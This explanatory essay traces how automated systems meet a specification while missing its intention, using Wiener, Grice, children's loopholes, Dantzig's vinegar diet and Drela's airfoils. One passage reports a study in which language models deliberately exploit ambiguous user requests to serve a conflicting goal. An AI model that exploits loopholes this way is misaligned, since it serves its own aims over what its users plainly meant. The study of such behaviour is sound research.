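# Why literal instruction-following differs from doing what is meant: the gap between specified and intended behaviour in automated systems

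## What a program is told and what is meant

A computer program carries out the instruction, rule or goal its author gave it, which can differ from what the author wanted. This happens because people put only part of what they want into words and rely on the listener to infer the rest, which most programs cannot do.

Suppose someone asks a housemate to pick up some milk on the way home. If she agrees, she will buy a carton or two of the kind usually in the fridge, check the date and pay. If the shop is closed, she will try the one on the next street, but she won't drive to another town. If her sister calls from a hospital, she will forget the milk, and nobody will mind. None of this was in the request, and the person who made it probably hadn't thought of most of it, though they could have answered at once if she had phoned to ask.

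The *intention* is what the person who gives an instruction wants to happen, including what they would say only if asked. The *specification* is what the system receives, which may be an instruction, a rule, an objective, a test or a formal statement. The *gap* is the difference between behaviour that meets the specification and behaviour that meets the intention. Forty cartons meet the specification "some milk" but not the intention, even if nobody ever thought of forty cartons.

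A gap is different from a malfunction. If a shopping program crashes, or orders bread, it has departed from its specification, and an engineer can find the fault by comparing the two. If it orders forty cartons because the bulk price was lowest, there is no such fault to find. Every part works and the result is still wrong. (The line does depend on what one counts as the specification. When a programmer types a plus for a minus, the processor executes the plus faithfully. The programmer's colleagues will call the program broken and the chip's designers will call the chip fine, and both are right.)

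### Lovelace and Wiener

In 1843 Ada Lovelace translated an article about the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but not built, and added her own notes. In these *Notes by the Translator*, she warned against exaggerated ideas of what the engine could do. She wrote in Note G, which the notebook *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reproduces in full, that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to ..." Her subject was the limits of machine originality, but the words "know how" also put a burden on the person giving the order, because the engine will do what they said even if they failed to say exactly what they wanted.

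Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), wanted people to reject "in its entirety" the idea that machines stay under our control because they can produce only what we put into them, a conclusion people drew from views like Lovelace's. His evidence in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) came from checkers. The simplest game-playing machine gives fixed weights to things like pieces gained and mobility, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning machine stops between games, works out from the record of past games which weights would have corresponded best to winning, and plays on with those, so it uses weights that nobody put in. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such machines could beat the people who had programmed them.

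Lovelace and Wiener are easier to reconcile than they look. The machine produced its own method of play, but its makers had supplied the aim of winning and so the standard for judging that play.

That standard is called an *objective function*, the number that an optimiser or a fitting program has to make as large or as small as possible. For the checkers machine, it is roughly the number of games won. A *constraint* is a limit that the answer must satisfy, such as the rules about which moves are legal. The *scorer* is the program or person that grades an output, and AI researchers also use the terms verifier, grader, evaluator and test suite. The checkers machine is an early relative of *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries things, a scorer grades them, and the training procedure adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

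Checkers is an unusually safe place to do this, because winning the game is all that anybody wants from the game. Outside games the objective is nearly always a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people really want. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner wants profit, and bottles produced are a decent proxy for profit as long as someone buys them. The factory runs perfectly, and unsold bottles bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A constraint tying output to sales would have saved him, but he had never needed to say such a thing to a human foreman. (The mathematician George Dantzig made an omission of the same kind when he had a computer work out his diet.)

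Wiener's other example was a machine that learned to direct a push-button war. It could not learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might well find a policy that won on points but destroyed the nation.

Norbert Wiener compared literal instruction-following in machines to stories in which magic grants exactly what is wished for. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200, and soon afterwards an official from his son's factory arrives to say that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is sending £200 in consolation. Wiener advised that we "had better be quite sure" that the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire and not an imitation of it.

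People quote that advice more often than the condition Wiener attached to it. He was writing about machines that act so fast and irrevocably that nobody can step in before they finish. Where people can step in, a badly chosen purpose is a nuisance that they correct as they go. But they need to know when to step in, as well as have a way to do it. Wiener compared the lack of such information to locomotor ataxia, in which patients with sound muscles may still be unable to stand because they can no longer sense their body's position. Similarly, the owner of the bottle factory could have halted the line on any morning of those six months, but he had no idea that he should.

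### How listeners work out what was meant

Human foremen and housemates close the gap so routinely that it is hard to notice them doing it. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher H. P. Grice gave the best-known account of how they manage. He began from the observation that talk is usually a joint effort with a purpose, or at least a direction, that both sides recognise. Under his *cooperative principle*, each speaker should contribute what that purpose requires at that point in the exchange. He divided the principle into maxims: speakers should say as much as the purpose needs and no more; not say what they believe to be false or have no evidence for; be relevant; and be clear, brief and orderly.

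In one of his examples a man is standing beside a car that is plainly going nowhere. He tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and the passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. As it stands the reply is a piece of local geography. The driver gets from there to something useful in a few steps:

1. The passer-by has given no sign that he is unwilling to cooperate.
2. His remark would be irrelevant unless he thought that the garage was open, or might be, and had petrol to sell.
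3. He can expect the driver to see this, and he has done nothing to stop him thinking it.
4. So he means that the driver can probably get petrol there.

Grice called a conclusion of this kind a *conversational implicature*. It is not part of what the words themselves mean, so the passer-by could have added that the garage closes on Sundays without contradicting himself. If he knew the garage was shut and didn't say so, his sentence would still be true, but the driver would not get any petrol there.

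According to Grice, a hearer works out an implicature from the conventional meaning of the words and what they refer to, the cooperative principle and its maxims, the context, and background knowledge. Both speaker and hearer must have all of this available, and must know or assume that they both do. An ordinary program has something like the meaning and reference of the words, but very little of the rest. Programmers have tried to make up the difference since at least DWIM ("do what I mean"), an early system that guessed what its users had intended to type.

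Grice's examples are mostly statements, whereas programs mostly get orders, but he thought his account should cover orders too. He had written the maxims as if the purpose of talk were to exchange information, and he called this too narrow because people also talk to direct what others do. He found the same expectations in practical help, even where nobody need speak. He gave the example of someone mending a car who needs four screws and expects to be handed four, not two or six. Similarly, a cook who needs sugar does not expect salt, and one who is mixing ingredients does not expect a good book, or even an oven cloth, though the cloth will be welcome later.

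Davies (2000) argued that people who write about Grice tend to confuse his technical use of "cooperative" with the everyday idea of cooperation. Grice's own text supports this distinction. He pointed out that two people mending a car together share an immediate aim, even though each may be planning to drive off in it and leave the other stranded. Working out what someone means requires an assumption about how they are talking, but no goodwill towards them, so a listener can understand a request exactly without wanting to grant it.

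### Loopholes

A child can follow an instruction literally while understanding that something else was meant. The cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman told BOLD, a website about child development, that when he said to his five-year-old that it was time to put the phone down, the boy put it down on the table and kept watching his video. "It's clear that he knew what I meant," Ullman said.

Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman turned this into a research programme. Their 2021 paper, *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, defines a loophole as an interpretation that the words allow but the speaker did not intend, and that the listener chooses on purpose. It opens with a mother who says she does not want to see anything on the floor when she comes back. She returns to find the toys in a heap on the bed.

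Researchers first surveyed 260 American parents about 425 children aged 3 to 18. After reading a definition of a loophole, more than nine in ten parents could tell one from plain disobedience in two short stories. Parents reported that 60 per cent of the children used loopholes or had done so in the past. On average the habit began at 5.6 years, peaked at 7.4 and tapered off at 9.3. One child who was told to do some reading read a single sentence, and another who was told to stop jumping on "that couch" moved to the other couch. These reports rely on parents' memories, and the ages are rough. A few parents dated the first loophole to age two, but the researchers suspect those children had simply misunderstood.

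The researchers guessed that people use loopholes instead of refusing because the consequences are milder. They wrote nine stories from the parents' anecdotes, each with three endings in which the child obeys, refuses or finds a loophole, and had 55 adults rate the consequences on a four-point scale. The adults expected loopholes to bring about two thirds of a point less trouble than refusal, and to upset the parent less, by a similar amount. They also expected the parent to find loopholes funnier than either refusal or obedience. A pilot with only 20 children aged 4 to 10 gave results in the same direction. One of the older children described a loophole as "doing what her mom said but not exactly what her mom meant", which is also a good definition of the gap between specified and intended behaviour.

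The group's larger follow-up, *Learning Loopholes*, included four studies and 733 participants. In one that bears on motive, children aged 5 to 10 predicted that other children would be more likely to exploit a loophole when their goals conflicted with the request. According to Scientific American's *Let Kids Be ‘Little Lawyers’*, four-year-olds in the study expected a loophole to cause as much trouble as defiance, while children from five to eight expected it to cause less. By eight, children could reliably invent loopholes on demand. Children also get better during these years at working out what people mean beyond what they say. The ability to misread a request on purpose therefore seems to grow along with the ability to understand it, as one would expect if the first depends on the second.

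People's leniency towards loopholes has limits. Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023), in *Skirting the Sacred*, gave 360 adults stories about other adults and asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, how much trouble each response would bring. Half read neutral stories. In one, a housemate asks Omar not to bounce his ball in the kitchen, so he bounces it in the living room. The other half read stories involving a moral offence. In one, a friend tells Finn to put back a package he stole from a porch, so he puts it back and steals a different one. In the neutral stories, participants rated loopholes 1.1 points below refusal, though still 4.3 points above compliance. In the moral stories, the difference from refusal shrank to a quarter of a point, too small to distinguish from chance. A second experiment asked 150 people for a direct comparison and again found that loopholes lost their advantage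 in the moral setting, although people did not judge them worse than refusal. It seems that people treat literal compliance as a partial excuse at best, and stop accepting it when the harm is serious.

### Understanding and being willing

Bridgers and colleagues also sketched how a listener might arrive at a loophole, separating inferring what the speaker wants from planning what to do, which ordinary obedience runs together. The listener first infers the speaker's wishes, much as in Grice's account, and then plans a response. If the plan that serves the speaker looks bad for the listener, the listener searches the other meanings the words could have, weighting each by how useful it would be to the listener. The listener then picks a convenient meaning and acts as if the speaker had intended it, despite having correctly inferred what the speaker wanted.

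To close the gap, a system must therefore work out what the person meant and be disposed to act on it. A two-year-old who heaps toys on the bed may not understand what was meant, while a seven-year-old who does the same more likely understands but isn't disposed to act on it, and the result alone doesn't show which is the case. One nine-year-old in the pilot saw this difficulty when judging a boy who was told to stop playing on an Xbox and then picked up a PlayStation. The child reasoned that the boy should get no trouble, because he might have been confused, or a little, because maybe he knew.

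The remedy depends on which of the two is missing. Explanation helps a listener who has misunderstood, but one who understood and wanted something else will look for the next loophole in the explanation, so the remedy has to change what they want or what they stand to lose. Wiener also noticed this second problem, in a passage comparing machines with slaves. He wrote that a slaveholder wants a slave who is both intelligent enough to help and completely subservient, and that these qualities do not go together.

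For most of the history of computing, only the first problem existed. In 2021, Bridgers and colleagues wrote that machines do not wilfully misunderstand goals "any more than a bridge is being lazy by falling down". This is plainly true of a program that minimises the cost of a diet, because it contains nothing about what its author meant beyond the numbers typed in. It is less obviously true of a *language model*, a program that is trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues and can therefore answer requests in ordinary language. It is less obvious still for an *agent*, an AI system, now usually built around a language model, that takes a series of actions, such as running programs, to complete a task.

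In 2025 Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, put language models in the position of the child with the toys. They gave each model a goal, then an ambiguous user request that conflicted with it. In one scenario the model's goal is to keep as many of its rings as it can, and the user asks for "some gold rings". The user almost certainly wants more than one, but "some" can at a stretch mean one. The stronger models found the ambiguity and exploited it, and those that did so spelled out the ambiguity and the conflict of goals in their reasoning, so their behaviour is hard to describe as a failure to understand. But Choi and colleagues supplied the conflicting goal themselves, so their experiment shows that models can do what Ullman's son did with the phone, but not how often they would have a reason to.

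## A computed diet with 500 gallons of vinegar, and a wing shaped for one speed

George Dantzig's diet program produced absurd menus, although it only did arithmetic on a table of foods and could not look for loopholes. Dantzig, an American mathematician, had founded *linear programming*, a method for finding the best plan when resources are limited, in 1947. In the early 1950s he moved to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and his doctor advised him to lose weight. He decided to use RAND's IBM 701 computer to choose his meals, as he recalled in *The Diet Problem* (1990).

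He gave it data on more than 500 foods, a set of nutritional requirements and a ceiling of 1,500 calories a day. He thought the trouble with diets was that one is always hungry, so he chose an objective function meant to maximise fullness. It scored each food by its weight minus the weight of its water. This is a reasonable proxy for fullness among ordinary foods in ordinary amounts, where it favours bread over cucumber. His colleague Ray Fulkerson asked if he was crazy, because mathematicians solved such models to produce schedules for other people to follow.

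On the first evening, Dantzig's wife, Anne, rang at five to ask what to cook. He read out the amounts, and she found the diet a bit weird but conceivable. Then he came to the last item, 500 gallons of vinegar, and she laughed. Dantzig assumed there was a mistake and found it in his data source, which listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water, so every ounce counted as an ounce of fullness. He decided that vinegar was not a food and took it off the list.

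The next day's menu included 200 bouillon cubes. The data were correct this time, since a bouillon cube does contain very little water, but much of the rest is salt. Dantzig tried four cubes in a cup of hot water for breakfast and had to spit it out. He called his doctor to ask why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, when too much was surely dangerous. The doctor replied that no limit was needed, because "most people had enough sense not to consume too much".

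The salt limit was always intended, in the sense that any nutritionist would have stated it if asked. The people who drew up the requirements wrote them for readers who would keep eating more or less normal food. Dantzig allowed himself three bouillon cubes a day and ran the program again. Textbook versions now tend to include a salt limit. NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem* lists sodium among the usual constraints, and still warns readers to check the menu before eating it.

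It produced two pounds of bran. Anne doubted he would even make it to the hospital, and offered to buy finely milled bran and limit him to a couple of cupfuls. He put that limit into the model. The next day's menu was almost the same, except that two pounds of blackstrap molasses had replaced the bran, apparently because the two were nutritionally similar. Anne then got tired of the game and took over his diet.

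Dantzig wrote that upper bounds on variables in linear programming began with the limit on bouillon cubes. The dates are consistent with this, since he joined RAND in 1952 and published short-cut methods for such problems in *Upper Bounds, Secondary Constraints, and Block Triangularity in Linear Programming* (1955). But by his own account in *Linear Programming* (2002), his doctoral thesis had already dealt with variables confined between zero and one, so the idea probably came only partly from the cubes. He also told the story with different numbers in *George Dantzig*, an interview with Irv Lustig, where the vinegar came to "a couple of gallons" and the limit was two cubes.

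### Why the menus were so lopsided

A linear program has a list of quantities to choose, here the amount of each food. Its objective function, or score, is a weighted sum of those quantities, and each constraint keeps another weighted sum above or below some limit. "Linear" means every unit of a food counts the same, so the two-hundredth bouillon cube adds as much to the score as the first.

When Dantzig presented the idea to a meeting of economists and mathematicians, the statistician Harold Hotelling stood up, said that we all know the world is nonlinear, and sat down. John von Neumann answered for Dantzig that the speaker had stated his axioms, and that people should use the method only where those axioms held. Dantzig later agreed that the world is nonlinear, but pointed out that linear inequalities can approximate most of the nonlinear relations that planners meet. The limit on bouillon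 cubes is a crude approximation of this kind, because it treats the first three cubes as equally acceptable and forbids a fourth.

Linearity also explains why the answers were so extreme. With two foods, the permitted menus form a flat shape with straight sides. With 500 foods the shape has 500 dimensions and nobody can picture it, but the same reasoning works:

1. Start from any permitted menu and change the amounts in some fixed proportion, which amounts to walking in a straight line.
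2. Along that line the score rises steadily, falls steadily or stays level. If it falls, turn round.
3. Keep walking until a limit gets in the way, then walk along that limit until another one does, and so on.
4. The walk ends at a corner, and the score has not dropped on the way.

So some corner is at least as good as every other menu, unless the score can rise without limit. Mathematicians call the corners *extreme points*. Dantzig's *simplex method* moves from one corner to a better neighbouring one until no neighbour is better.

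If there are nine nutritional limits, a diet at a corner has at most nine foods in amounts between zero and their caps, and every other food is either absent or at its cap. A varied diet, with a little of most things, is far from any corner unless somebody adds many more constraints.

The economist George Stigler had met the same problem in 1945, when he looked for the cheapest way to get nine nutrients from 77 foods. His answer cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices and consisted of wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans. Two years later, as a test of the simplex method, nine clerks with desk calculators worked on the problem for about 120 working days and brought the cost down to $39.69. Stigler knew that he had left out taste, variety and the prestige of foods, and wrote that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone" (quoted on the economics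 blog Conversable Economist). Dieticians' cheap diets cost two or three times as much because they allowed for these things.

A made-up example with three foods and one constraint, at most 1,500 kcal a day, is small enough to solve by hand. The score is dry weight, as in Dantzig's model. The corners of the feasible region are eating nothing and the three menus that get all 1,500 kcal from a single food.

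| Food | kcal per 100 g | Dry weight per 100 g | Amount that uses 1,500 kcal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 250 | 65 g | 600 g | 390 g |
| Vegetables | 30 | 8 g | 5 kg | 400 g |
| Vinegar, wrong figure | 20 | 100 g | 7.5 kg | 7,500 g |
| Vinegar, corrected | 20 | 5 g | 7.5 kg | 375 g |

With the wrong figure the answer is 7.5 kg of vinegar, and nothing else comes close. (This is about two US gallons, which matches the later version of Dantzig's story. At the same rate 500 gallons would contain nearly 380,000 kcal, so either his data also gave vinegar almost no calories or the number grew in the telling.)

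Correcting the figure removes the vinegar, but the answer becomes 5 kg of vegetables, which is still not a diet. Capping vegetables at 1 kg limits them to 300 kcal and leaves 1,200 kcal for 480 g of bread. A person could eat this menu, and its score is 392 g (80 g from the vegetables and 312 g from the bread), 2 per cent lower than before.

Once the data are corrected, the three single-food menus score between 375 and 400. The objective function therefore gives nearly the same score to a loaf of bread and 7.5 kg of vinegar, though they are very different to eat, and small differences in score determine the program's choice. Capping a food barely changes the best score, because another menu nearly always scores almost as well. But the replacement may be just as odd, as happened when molasses replaced bran.

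The vinegar was a different kind of fault, an error in the data. Dantzig told Lustig that the most invalid criticism of optimisation was that it is a waste of time when nobody knows the exact input data. He was right that small errors often matter little, but the effect of a large error depends on its direction. If a typing error makes a food look worse than it is, the program leaves the food out and the mistake goes unnoticed, whereas an error that makes a food look much better leads the program to fill the menu with it. An optimiser searching 500 foods therefore tends to pick the ones with large errors in their favour.

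### What happens to the things nobody mentioned

Before 1947, military planners rarely had an objective function. They worked from ground rules set by senior officers, sometimes hundreds of them, and Dantzig gave Lustig a typical one: "Go ask General Arnold which alternative he prefers." Dantzig replaced the rules with a single explicit objective, because no one can compute a plan while repeatedly stopping to consult the general. This made large-scale planning possible, but it also ended the consultations through which the general's unstated wishes had been getting into the plan.

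Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete objective does harm. In their model, the state of the world is a list of *L* numerical attributes, and a person's utility *U* increases with each one. Resources are scarce, so only states with *C* ≤ 0 are possible, where *C* measures how much a state uses and also increases with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a machine a proxy objective that includes only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is less than *L*. The machine then changes the world step by step, in any way that resources permit, to make the proxy as high as possible.

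Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first proved that if this process settles down, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose one of them were still above that value. The machine could then lower it a little, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy does mention, and score higher, so its score was not yet at the maximum. The machine lowers the omitted attributes only because they use resources without adding to its score.

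This may not matter much if the floors are comfortable. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which it matters without limit, so that *every* incomplete proxy, pursued for long enough, takes the person below any level of utility one cares to name:

- For any level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, if one pushes the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad.
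- At least one unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor, so that things can get very bad before it stops falling.

The compactness usually comes from diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as ∂*U*/∂*s* divided by ∂*C*/∂*s*, which is roughly the extra utility from spending one more unit of resources on it. Given some technical assumptions, compactness holds if this ratio shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. Compactness is also necessary, because without it one can construct an incomplete proxy, and a route to its maximum, along which the person's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

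Their example is a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. None of the four can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. Suppose the site starts at 3 for each of these and 6.4 for each of the others, a total of 18.8. Moving resources towards revenue and engagement helps at first, and the total reaches its maximum of 20 when all four are at 5. But the proxy can still rise, so the machine continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 and the other two are at zero, for a total of 14.1. Someone who checked only early in the run would have concluded that the proxy was working.

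The bouillon, bran and molasses fit this account fairly well. Calories were the scarce resource, fullness was the only thing scored, and taste and digestion were left out. The vinegar doesn't fit, because the model assumes that the proxy correctly measures the things it includes.

The result has limits that people who cite it as a general law of optimisation should keep in mind. It needs attributes that compete. If the most filling foods were also the tastiest, then maximising fullness would do no damage to taste. It also concerns what happens in the long run, and a machine that stops early may have done only good. (*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among several that discuss limiting the power of optimisation for this reason.)

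Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two solutions. In the first, if the machine can hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. But someone has to know which attributes to hold fixed, and anyone who knew that could have mentioned them.

The other way is to keep revising the objective. At each revision, the person picks the *J* attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the ones they currently care most about. Utility then keeps improving until the *J* + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, provided that the machine changes the world slowly compared with the revisions and does not waste resources. The condition about waste is a strong one. Without it, a machine might destroy a great deal of something the objective leaves out for a tiny gain on the proxy, and the only safe policy is to switch it off at once. The condition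 about speed is close to Wiener's requirement that people be able to step in before the machine has finished. Dantzig met it easily, because there was only one menu a day and somebody read it before anything was eaten.

### Drela's airfoils

*Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization* (1998), by the MIT aerodynamicist Mark Drela, describes errors that even a specialist could miss, unlike the obviously wrong 500 gallons of vinegar. In 1987, Drela had used traditional methods to design a wing section, or airfoil, for Daedalus, a human-powered aircraft. He later tried to improve it with an optimiser that could adjust the shape through dozens of parameters.

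He fixed the lift coefficient, a measure of lift that allows for the wing's size and the airspeed, and minimised drag. (In level flight an aircraft of a given weight needs a higher lift coefficient when it flies more slowly, so fixing one comes close to fixing the speed.) With no other constraints the wing became very thin and turned into a shape that nobody could build, as Drela had expected. After several attempts he settled on constraints for the thickness at two places, the angles of the leading and trailing edges, and the wing's tendency to pitch its nose down. With these in place and 40 free parameters, the drag fell by 13 per cent. (The drag coefficients he prints imply nearer 16.)

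Drela then calculated the drag at lift coefficients he had not given the optimiser, much as a statistician uses held-out data to catch overfitting, where a model fits the data it was built on but little else. Drag had improved only near the design point. The more parameters he allowed, the narrower the useful range became, until it had almost disappeared. For practical purposes, the optimised wings were considerably worse than the one he had started with.

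The cause was a bump on the optimised wing's surface. At the low speeds of a human-powered aircraft, the smooth layer of air next to the wing separates from the surface, turns turbulent and reattaches further back, enclosing a pocket of slow air called a separation bubble. Mixing there adds drag. The bump was exactly where the bubble sat and filled it in, but the bubble moves when the lift coefficient changes. At lower values, the air separated from the bump and formed a bigger bubble than before. At higher values, the flow turned turbulent too early and the wing soon stalled.

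An obvious fix was to specify low drag at two lift coefficients, one at each end of the aircraft's operating range. This produced a wing with two bumps, which performed well at those two values and worse away from them. Specifying six values produced six bumps. Drela doubted that even the most experienced aerodynamicist could have foreseen this, and wrote of the "almost devious cleverness" of an optimiser with many parameters. But he clearly placed the fault in the problem he had set, which the optimiser had solved correctly.

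Drela found much the same at jet speeds, where the feature that moves is a shock wave. He minimised the drag of a well-known airfoil, the RAE-2822, at Mach 0.74, or 74 per cent of the speed of sound. When he held the thickness constant at one point along the section, the drag fell by 40 per cent, but the wing got thinner on average across the box that carries its structural load. He then constrained the bending strain instead, which preserved the box but produced a deep hollow in the underside just in front of it. At Mach 0.74, the new shape had no shock wave and 37 per cent less drag than the original. It had considerably more drag than the original at lower speeds, and its drag rose steeply just above Mach 0.74.

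Adding design points moved the flaw each time, but also shrank it. On the human-powered wing, the penalty between the sampled values was much smaller with six design points than with two, and the result seemed slightly better than the original over part of the range. At jet speeds, optimising for four Mach numbers gave four shallow bumps and a wing that Drela considered an attractive improvement, apart from the hollow, a rather thin trailing edge and a stronger tendency to pitch down.

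Drela concluded that the number of flight conditions has to grow in proportion to the number of design parameters, because each extra parameter lets the optimiser shape finer details, and only more conditions can penalise details that work at one speed alone. Each extra condition adds to the computing. Limiting the number of parameters takes less computing but may rule out the best designs. An earlier study, *Application of numerical optimization to the design of advanced supercritical airfoils*, avoided extra drag at lower speeds with a single constraint on the drag at one other Mach number. Drela noted that early work on airfoil optimisation used relatively few parameters, which may be why one constraint was enough.

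### Repairing one constraint at a time

Dantzig and Drela both dealt with each bad answer by forbidding it and running the program again. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, argues that this tends to produce the closest thing to the bad answer that the new rule still allows. Whatever made bran score well also made similar foods score well, and molasses was the most similar one without a cap. According to the article, this pattern is to be expected when a program searches for whatever scores best, the possibilities are too many and varied to list, and the people in charge cannot write down exactly what they value. In noughts and crosses, one can ban the centre square and be sure that no other square is equivalent to it, but nobody can be sure of that when banning one of 500 foods.

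To plan his own meals, Dantzig built a system that maximises something minus a list of exceptions. Drela concluded that optimising airfoils in practice is still trial and error, with the designer repeatedly revising the statement of the problem instead of the shape. A reply beneath the article objects that sensible people would never build a system like Dantzig's, because the design is hopeless from the start. That may still turn out to be right as a prediction about advanced AI.

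How well this works depends on the problem. Drela's wings improved because he could identify what was missing (other speeds) and add more speeds until the gaps between them were small. Each of Dantzig's caps limited a single food and didn't help him predict the next cap, so he might have needed several hundred, and by then he would have chosen most of the menu himself.

A broader rule is not always enough either. In a textbook model of the diet problem, AMPL's *Diet and Other Input Models* changes the requirement from at least a certain amount of each vitamin to exactly that amount. The resulting diet is more varied and consists of about 20 packages of chicken, about 16 of macaroni cheese and about 4 of meat loaf, but the chapter says it will need much more extensive changes before anyone would accept it. Later menu planners added rules about how many meals must pass before a dish is repeated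 and which foods belong together, such as bread and butter.

One can also repair the objective. *The Cost of Decent Subsistence* describes how to estimate the way people's liking for a food depends on how much of it they eat and how often. The program then maximises total liking within a budget and the dietary limits. If liking falls with repetition, a second pound of molasses is worth less than the first, so nobody has to cap it. This method handles many foods at once, including ones that have not yet caused problems, but it takes much more work than typing in a limit. It also would not have kept the vinegar out of the diet if the new figures had contained an error of the same size.

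Patching also makes the remaining errors harder to notice. Each of Dantzig's repairs began with a *plausibility check*, in which a person compares a result with what they already know about the world. Anne could do this over the phone. But each patch removes an answer that failed the check, so the wrong answers that remain are increasingly ones that pass it. The menu of bread and vegetables in the worked example looks sensible but contains almost no fat, and someone might follow it for months before that became apparent. Experimenters have had to measure how often people catch these less obvious errors.

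Drela still found optimisers useful, mainly as a quick source of ideas when a designer's intuition has run out. Anne Dantzig used the menus in much the same way. She told her husband they had some good ideas, and she used the ones she liked to make up her own diet. She did not need to be given a limit for salt. Her husband lost 22 pounds on the diet.

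## A decay curve that two different laws fit

Anne Dantzig could reject a menu because she already knew what people eat. A scientist fitting a curve to measurements usually knows less beforehand, since the aim is to learn what produced them.

The usual method is *least squares*. Take a radioactive substance, which loses the same fraction of itself every hour. The amount left after *x* hours is *a* exp(−*bx*), where *a* is the amount at the start and *b* is the decay rate. (At a rate of 1 per hour, about 37 per cent is left after an hour.) A detector pointed at a mixture measures the sum of several such terms. If the scientist thinks the mixture contains two substances, the program has four parameters to find, and it goes about it like this:

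1. Start from a guess at the two amounts and the two rates.
2. For each measurement, subtract the value that the formula gives from the measured value. The difference is the *residual*.
3. Square the residuals and add them up. Squaring stops positive and negative residuals from cancelling, and makes one big miss cost more than several small ones.
4. Change the parameters a little in whatever way lowers the total, and repeat until no small change lowers it.

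The total is the objective function:

*S* = Σ (*y*ᵢ − *a*₁ exp(−*b*₁*x*ᵢ) − *a*₂ exp(−*b*₂*x*ᵢ))²

The scientist wants to know how many substances there are and how fast each one decays. The specification contains only the data, the form of the law and the instruction to minimise *S*. Meeting the specification answers the scientist's question only if no other law would have produced nearly the same data.

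The review *Exponential analysis in physical phenomena* lists semiconductor physics, fluorescence, reaction kinetics and medical imaging among the many fields that depend on fits like this. Pereyra and Scherer (2009) explain in *Exponential Data Fitting* that these fits are widely used because sums of exponentials are the solutions of a simple and very common kind of differential equation.

### Lanczos's three exponentials

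The mathematician and physicist Cornelius Lanczos published the classic warning in his 1956 textbook *Applied Analysis*. His data come from a sum of three exponentials:

*y* = 0.0951 exp(−*x*) + 0.8607 exp(−3*x*) + 1.5576 exp(−5*x*)

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still distributes the example. NIST's *Lanczos1* gives the value of *y* at 24 points, from *x* = 0 to *x* = 1.15. A sum of only two exponentials follows almost the same curve:

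*y* = 2.202 exp(−4.45*x*) + 0.305 exp(−1.58*x*)

| *x* | Three terms (true) | Two terms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5134 | 2.5070 | −0.0064 |
| 0.5 | 0.3776 | 0.3764 | −0.0012 |
| 1 | 0.0883 | 0.0885 | +0.0002 |

At none of the 24 points do the two laws differ by as much as 0.6 per cent. An instrument that reads to two decimals would give the same reading for both at 23 of them. (The exception is *x* = 0.2, where one law gives 1.12 and the other 1.13.)

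Either law is good enough for finding the value of *y* at *x* = 0.33, but the two-term law describes the sample incorrectly. It has two processes instead of three, and neither of its rates matches a real one. Its two terms have absorbed the contribution of the middle process. The fast term's amplitude has risen from 1.56 to 2.20 and its rate has fallen from 5 to 4.45, while the slow term's amplitude has risen from 0.10 to 0.31 and its rate from 1 to 1.58.

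If *x* is in hours, the three substances in the sample have half-lives of about 42, 14 and 8 minutes, but the two-term law gives about 26 and 9 minutes. A chemist who looked up those two values in a table of isotopes would be searching for substances that were never in the sample, and might find some that matched.

The program has done its job. Varah (1982), in *On Fitting Exponentials by Nonlinear Least Squares*, fitted two exponentials to 33 values of Lanczos's curve, from *x* = 0 to 3.2. The best fit was about 2.22 exp(−4.47*x*) + 0.29 exp(−1.52*x*), close to the pair above. Even those two rates are not fixed precisely. If each value may be wrong by 0.001, rates of 1.27 and 4.33 are also acceptable, as are 1.8 and 4.6. Varah considered numerical results with two exponentials dubious, and wrote that "those with three or more are almost certainly meaningless".

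That is a little too strong, because it depends on how good the data are. NIST has three versions of the example that differ only in rounding, and for each one it certifies the best three-term fit. The smallest of the three processes suffers most:

| Data | Amount (true value 0.0951) | Rate (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 digits | 0.0951 | 1.000 |
| 6 digits | 0.0963 ± 0.0007 | 1.006 ± 0.003 |
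| 5 digits | 0.087 ± 0.017 | 0.95 ± 0.10 |

The middle row comes from NIST's *Lanczos2* and the last from NIST's *Lanczos3*, whose data stop at the fourth decimal. Rounding there changes no value by more than 0.00005, yet it changes the smallest amount by 0.008, about 165 times as much. The uncertainty in that amount grows roughly in proportion to the errors in the data. With data rounded to two decimals, which is a hundred times coarser, it would be about 1.7, or 18 times the amount itself. The proportionality would fail well before that point, but the amount would also become impossible to measure well before then. These fits also had the advantage of being given the correct number of terms, three.

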